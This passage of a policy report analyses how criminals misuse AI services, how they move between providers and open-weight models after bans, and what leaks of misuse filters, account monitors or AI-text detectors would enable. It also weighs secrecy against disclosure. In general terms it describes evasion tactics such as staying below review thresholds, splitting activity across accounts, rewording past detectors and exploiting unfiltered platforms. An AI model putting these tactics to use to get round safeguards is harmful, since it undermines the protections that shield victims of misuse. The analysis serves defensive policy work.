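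Talos also probably saw an unusually successful group, because someone who spends weeks building a criminal system leaves a longer and more interesting record than someone who gives up after one refusal. Talos doesn't say how many people's records it recovered or how many requests failed, so "most" is hard to interpret. The forums probably have the opposite bias, because people complain when a jailbreak stops working and have less reason to post when a chatbot does what they ask.

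The two sources agree that AI helps skilled people more than beginners. Talos found that beginners could build malicious tools that partly worked but could not improve them much, while experts achieved far more. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, many forum users said that AI helped only those who already knew what to ask for. Since Talos relies on what people did and Hughes and colleagues rely on what people said, this is among the better-supported findings about criminal use of AI.

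### What banned users did next

AI companies can read conversations on their own services, and they publish accounts of some of the operations they ban. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after being banned. It used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently intending to enter them into other AI models.

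Some people who misuse AI spread their activity over several accounts. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts used to develop malicious software and concluded that one Russian-speaking operator ran them. Banning a single account disrupts such an operator less, since they can continue with the others until the provider connects them.

Providers therefore try to ban the group as well as the account. After closing the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the scammers to regain access and shared identifying information with other companies and the authorities. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (August 2026), which seems to concern the same network, reports that OpenAI blocked new registrations.

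Many groups were using other services before the ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, also run from Cambodia, that combined ChatGPT with an automated chatbot to deceive young men in Indonesia. Some accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. The users in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) probably came from China and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

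Unfamiliarity with the alternatives usually limits displacement, but a group that already uses three models can shift work to the other two when one provider bans it, without having to find or learn anything new.

AI is sometimes only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians set up a fake research organisation and recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the organisation published was the recruits' own research. A ban from ChatGPT would have made fake documents harder to produce, but the organisation could have kept publishing.

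This fits what Hughes and colleagues found among ordinary criminals, who mostly added AI to schemes they were already running. OpenAI observed something similar in its October 2025 report. Experts who work against online abuse also see content as the area where AI helps most. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues held workshops with 43 of these experts for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), a study led by Google researchers. The experts said that AI had made harmful content easier to create, and they expected attackers to pull ahead at first and defenders to catch up later. These are informed opinions rather than first-hand accounts of misuse.

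Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were run by more capable offenders who hardly appear in the forum studies, including suspected state-sponsored groups and makers of commercial spyware. Anthropic thinks AI lets attackers work faster, on more targets and with fewer resources, whereas Hughes and colleagues saw little disruption of hacking. Both can be right, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse.

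Anthropic also reports that persistent groups continuously test its safeguards. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the reported misuse involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, the company's most capable. Stronger filters may have pushed misusers towards the older models, which would be displacement within a single company. But Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and people may have stayed with older models because of their lower price or because they had not yet tried the new one. Some misuse of the newer models may also have gone unnoticed.

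### Why there is no displacement rate

Neither forum studies nor provider reports measure displacement, which would require following a group of blocked users and counting how many stopped, came back or went elsewhere. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people and later recognises 150 of them on new accounts. Any number of the other 850 may have given up, while the rest returned unrecognised or moved to an open-weight model. The share who carried on somewhere is therefore between 15% and 100%, and the provider cannot narrow that range from its own records.

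Forum researchers can see people discussing a move from one service to another, but they do not know how many readers made it. People who gave up rarely say so. States and organised groups have little need for public advice, and a criminal with a working bypass has good reason to keep quiet, since the provider will close it once it becomes known. Hughes and colleagues answer that successful methods usually produce a market in tools and tutorials, which they would have noticed. This is a reasonable point about small-time criminals, who often earn money by selling to one another, but it does not apply to government hacking teams, which have nothing to sell.

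Unlike forum studies, provider reports cover only the misuse that companies detect on their own services, so they are likely to miss the most careful users. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in looking vigilant. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers think that attackers are using AI effectively. Readers can therefore infer little from the number of cases about how common such misuse is, though the cases themselves are not necessarily false.

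Providers already exchange information about banned groups, so they could get better data by counting how many reappear at another company within, say, three months. Records like those Talos recovered are even more useful because they come from the offender's own computer and can show both the refusal and the switch that follows, while a provider sees only its own half of that sequence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes software that searches anonymised usage data for misuse and for ways people get round safeguards. To produce a displacement rate, such data would have to include people who gave up as well as those who kept trying, and link each person's use of different models, which anonymisation makes difficult.

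## What the evidence predicts when a filter, monitor or detector leaks

Nobody has counted what blocked AI users do next, so predictions about a leak have to rely on studies of car thieves, fish vendors and phone users. How well those findings apply depends on how hard it is for an offender to move elsewhere, how good the substitute is, what he loses when an attempt fails, how easily others can copy a working method, and how fast the defender can repair the damage. AI misuse differs from most of the crimes studied in all these respects, though the differences don't always favour the misuser.

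### How well the crime findings carry over

Switching to an open-weight model is cheap and may even save a misuser money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are the prices developers advertise for running the models on their own servers, where somebody could still keep records. A misuser who wants no records has to run the model himself, which takes more work. When CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2, it used cloud servers with data-centre chips.

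The open-weight substitutes are also fairly good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

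Open models seem to be further behind on hacking. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on the newer GLM-5.3. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

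Open models' lag in months is an awkward measure here, because a misuser only needs a model good enough for the purpose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla says either kind will do for tasks under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its claim is hard to dispute for scam messages and fake reviews, which don't require anything close to the best model.

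Closed models still outperform open ones at difficult hacking. When CAISI tested models on turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2, an open model, earned 21% of the available points and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed one, earned 57%. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A filter on the best closed models therefore still denies a skilled attacker some capability, for a few months at a time. If he settles for an open model, its own safeguards will hardly slow him down. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions in CAISI's tests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack.

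An AI misuser who fails loses much less than most of the offenders in the crime studies did. A Chilean vendor caught with hake lost two weeks' earnings, and a car thief could go to jail, but someone whose request is blocked by a filter usually loses a few seconds. The finding that many offenders give up after a setback therefore applies poorly to filters. It applies somewhat better to bans, although having to spend $80 on a replacement account won't deter a professional much.

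Copying is also easier, because a forum post can reach everyone who wants it the same day. In the closest parallel, a pamphlet explained Colombia's poverty score, and even then manipulation took about four years to peak in the data.

The speed of repair favours the provider. Colombia kept using its leaked formula until 2003, whereas an AI company can change a filter for all its users at once. This is probably one reason forum users complain that bypasses last only about a week. But the company has to fix the flaw before describing the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the developers had published the fixes but before they had sent them to users. Providers of open-weight models lack the advantage of fast repair because nobody can recall the models.

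Together, these conditions suggest more displacement than the crime reviews found and much faster adaptation, but the damage should end sooner if the provider notices the leak and still controls the model.

### What each kind of leak would do

In the table, "test results" means knowing which attempts passed, whether from a company's leaked records or misusers' own trials. The words in brackets rate the evidence for each prediction.

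| What becomes known | Misuse filter | Account monitoring | AI-content detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Misuse moves to products without the filter (moderate) | Some misuse moves to unmonitored accounts, and some people who thought nobody was watching stop (moderate) | Fakes go to websites without a detector (weak) |
| Rule | Skilled users get through until the filter changes (moderate) | Activity gathers just below the level that triggers a review (moderate) | Little changes, because rewording already works (moderate) |
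| Schedule | Almost nothing changes (reasoning only) | Little changes if the provider keeps logs (reasoning only) | Fakes appear between scans (weak) |
| Test results | Casual users get through too, but briefly (moderate) | Misusers learn slowly and lose accounts (weak) | Misusers edit until the material passes (moderate) |

In the studies from Mexico, Colombia and Kenya, people who learned what a measure covered, or how its decisions were made, used that knowledge. This suggests that adversaries would also exploit what they learned from a leaked filter. How much less effective the filter would become is far less certain, because the Kenyan formulas were weak and participants had little to gain by gaming them.

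Expert testers in the bounty tests spent 30 hours finding the only high-risk flaw in Anthropic's final classifier without a leaked rule, so a leak could save a similar group roughly 30 hours at most. It could matter more to people who would never have spent 30 hours looking, but only if they had the skill to turn a rule into a working request.

A leaked list of successful attacks is more dangerous in the first few days than knowledge of the filter's rule, because using the list takes no skill. The list should also lose its value faster, because the provider has it too and can train the filter on every entry, while someone who understands the rule can keep inventing requests that aren't on any list.

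A leak that reveals where a filter isn't running may be the easiest to exploit. If Anthropic's contractors had known that the bioweapon filters weren't running on their platforms, they would have needed no technique to evade them. This leak is also the easiest to repair, since the provider can switch the filter on.

The best evidence on monitoring is about schedules and comes from the Chilean trial and Zou's pollution data, but it transfers badly to AI. An inspector sees only the fish on the stall that morning, and an air monitor samples only that day's air, but a reviewer who opens the logs on Friday can read Monday's conversations. A misuser who knew the day of the review would gain a few days before being banned. He would gain much more if the provider kept no records or looked only at live traffic.

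An adversary who learns the threshold that triggers a monitor can stay just below it or divide his activity among several accounts. But activity kept just below a threshold tends to cluster there. Camacho and Conover detected cheating on Colombia's poverty scores from such a cluster, and a provider that knows its threshold has leaked can look for one in its own data.

Learning about monitoring by trial and error is slow. A ban often comes late, and a misuser with forty conversations on his account may not be able to tell which one led to it. The vendors in Chile learned quickly, but they could stand beside the inspector and see where he looked. The biggest unknown is what misusers do when they learn only that monitoring exists, because the forum studies could not include those who quit.

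A leak matters least for detectors of AI-written text, because rewording can get text past them without any knowledge of how they work, as it did with DetectGPT in 2023. Newer detectors may do better, but if anyone can run the detector, misusers can already test as many texts as they like. Comparing texts with the provider's stored output worked much better against rewording. For that method, a leak about coverage, such as which models' output is stored, would matter more than a leak about the matching rule.

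### Attempts stopped and harm prevented

Even a provider that measures the effect of a leak may measure the wrong thing. Suppose 900 casual users and 100 skilled users each make one attempt to cause harm. Each casual user can do 1 unit of harm and each skilled user 20, for a total of 2,900 units. Before the leak, the filter stops 90% of the casual users and 50% of the skilled ones. After the leak, it stops 70% and 10%.

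| | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users stopped | 810 of 900 | 630 of 900 |
| Skilled users stopped | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All attempts stopped | 86% | 64% |
| Harm prevented | 1,810 units (62%) | 830 units (29%) |

The share of attempts stopped falls by about a quarter, but the harm prevented falls by more than half, because 40 skilled users account for 800 of the 980 units of harm no longer prevented. The provider would hardly see this in its count of blocked requests, since 180 of the 220 additional people who got through were casual users.

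All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on how unequal the users are. If each skilled user could do only 2 units of harm, the harm prevented would fall from 83% to 59%, close to the share of attempts prevented. Large differences between users seem more realistic for hacking, where both Talos and the forum researchers found that AI helps experts far more than beginners.

So far we have assumed that everyone the filter blocks gives up. Suppose instead that a fifth of the blocked casual users and four-fifths of the blocked skilled users switch to an open-weight model, where they do half as much harm. Before the leak, 162 casual users move and do 81 units of harm, and 40 skilled users move and do 400. The filter then prevents a net 1,329 units of harm instead of 1,810. After the leak, the filter blocks fewer people, so fewer move, and they do only 143 units of harm.

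| What blocked users do | Harm prevented before | Harm prevented after | Cost of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 1,810 (62%) | 830 (29%) | 980 |
| Some move to a model half as useful | 1,329 (46%) | 687 (24%) | 642 |
| The same people move to an equally useful model | 848 (29%) | 544 (19%) | 304 |

A leak does less harm when adversaries have a better substitute for the filtered model, because the filter was preventing less harm to begin with. Secrecy therefore matters most for abilities that only closed models have, such as the hardest kinds of hacking, and it matters less as open models catch up.

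Replacing a leaked filter quickly can also reduce the harm. Suppose everyone who is blocked gives up, the harm is spread evenly over a 30-day month, and the provider replaces the filter after seven days. The leak then causes about 229 units of harm instead of 980. But skilled users who hear of the leak may rush to exploit it. If they do their whole month's harm in that week, the total is 842 units, and the replacement prevents only 138.

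### The dispute over disclosure

The first argument for secrecy is that it slows adversaries down. Kenyans who had to guess the formula changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, and a misuser who has to discover a filter's limits by testing it will make similar mistakes. Hiding which people or products have a safeguard can also protect those that don't, as hidden Lojack trackers protected cars without them. Anthropic argues for some secrecy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it writes that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

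Secrecy delays attackers, and the delay matters more when the provider keeps changing the filter. If a group needs 30 hours to find a flaw and the filter stays the same for a year, the group can exploit the flaw for nearly all of that year. If the provider replaces the filter every five working days, and each replacement closes the flaw, the group spends most of each working week searching for a new one. Shared deterrence is a narrower argument for secrecy, since it applies only where coverage is incomplete and doesn't justify hiding how often a filter fails.

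Opponents of secrecy can point out that determined people learn the rule anyway. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Ghalme and colleagues showed that hiding a rule can even backfire, though this is less of a worry for misuse filters than for loan decisions.

The more serious objection is that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a company's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. The February 2026 report relied partly on an internal survey about use of Anthropic's model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the report's evidence was too weak to establish its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

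For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the August report to work from. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

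The review concerned the risk that Anthropic's own models would act against the company's wishes, so it is only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse by customers. Still, it shows that the dispute is hard to settle because the examples that best reveal a monitor's weaknesses to an evaluator are often also the most useful to a misuser.

Companies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to misuse. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern may be legitimate, but it needs a different defence from the claim that publication would help criminals.

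A company can also be unaware of its own gaps. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, apparently the one on the contractor platforms, that it had not noticed earlier. Secrecy probably helped keep misusers away from the gap, but an outside evaluator who asked what share of traffic the filters checked might have found it months sooner.

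Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Rival companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She is writing about humans losing control of AI, and few readers would use evidence about that to do harm. Some readers would use a report on misuse filters to do harm, since forum users already share papers on jailbreaks. Her argument therefore needs more exceptions for misuse. She already accepts some exceptions, and a report she worked on left out the investigators' prompts and code.

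### Publishing results without thresholds

A provider can publish how well a safeguard performs while withholding its thresholds, which products it doesn't cover and any attack that still works. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers come close to this. They give the hours of testing, the number of serious flaws and the share of ordinary requests refused, and a misuser can't learn from these figures what to type. Good results may also discourage some people, as news of Anthropic's bounty seems to have done on one forum.

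Bad results are riskier to publish. If a comparison showed that one named company's filter takes seven hours to break and another's takes ten minutes, misusers would know which company's model to target. Publishing it may still be right once the weaker company has had time to respond, because customers and regulators may not know which models are easy to misuse, and forum users already have a rough idea.

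A single overall figure can hide a filter's weakness against skilled attackers. In the worked example, a filter that stops 64% of attempts might look tolerable in a public report. Reporting separate figures for casual attackers (70%) and skilled attackers (10%) would show that the filter had nearly stopped working against the people who can do the most harm.

Evaluators can examine material that remains private, provided they are free to say how much it matters. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which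 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, carries a similar statement. This is better than a company's assurance alone, but readers learn only that something important is missing and have to trust METR's judgement of it.

The law leaves companies considerable room to choose what they disclose about their safeguards. Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a company reveal the threshold at which a filter blocks content. SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The EU code similarly lets companies leave out of their published summaries anything that would weaken their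 safeguards.

The American rules could change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override a good deal of state law. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. It reportedly does not cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*), which some people blocked by a closed model's filter would use instead.
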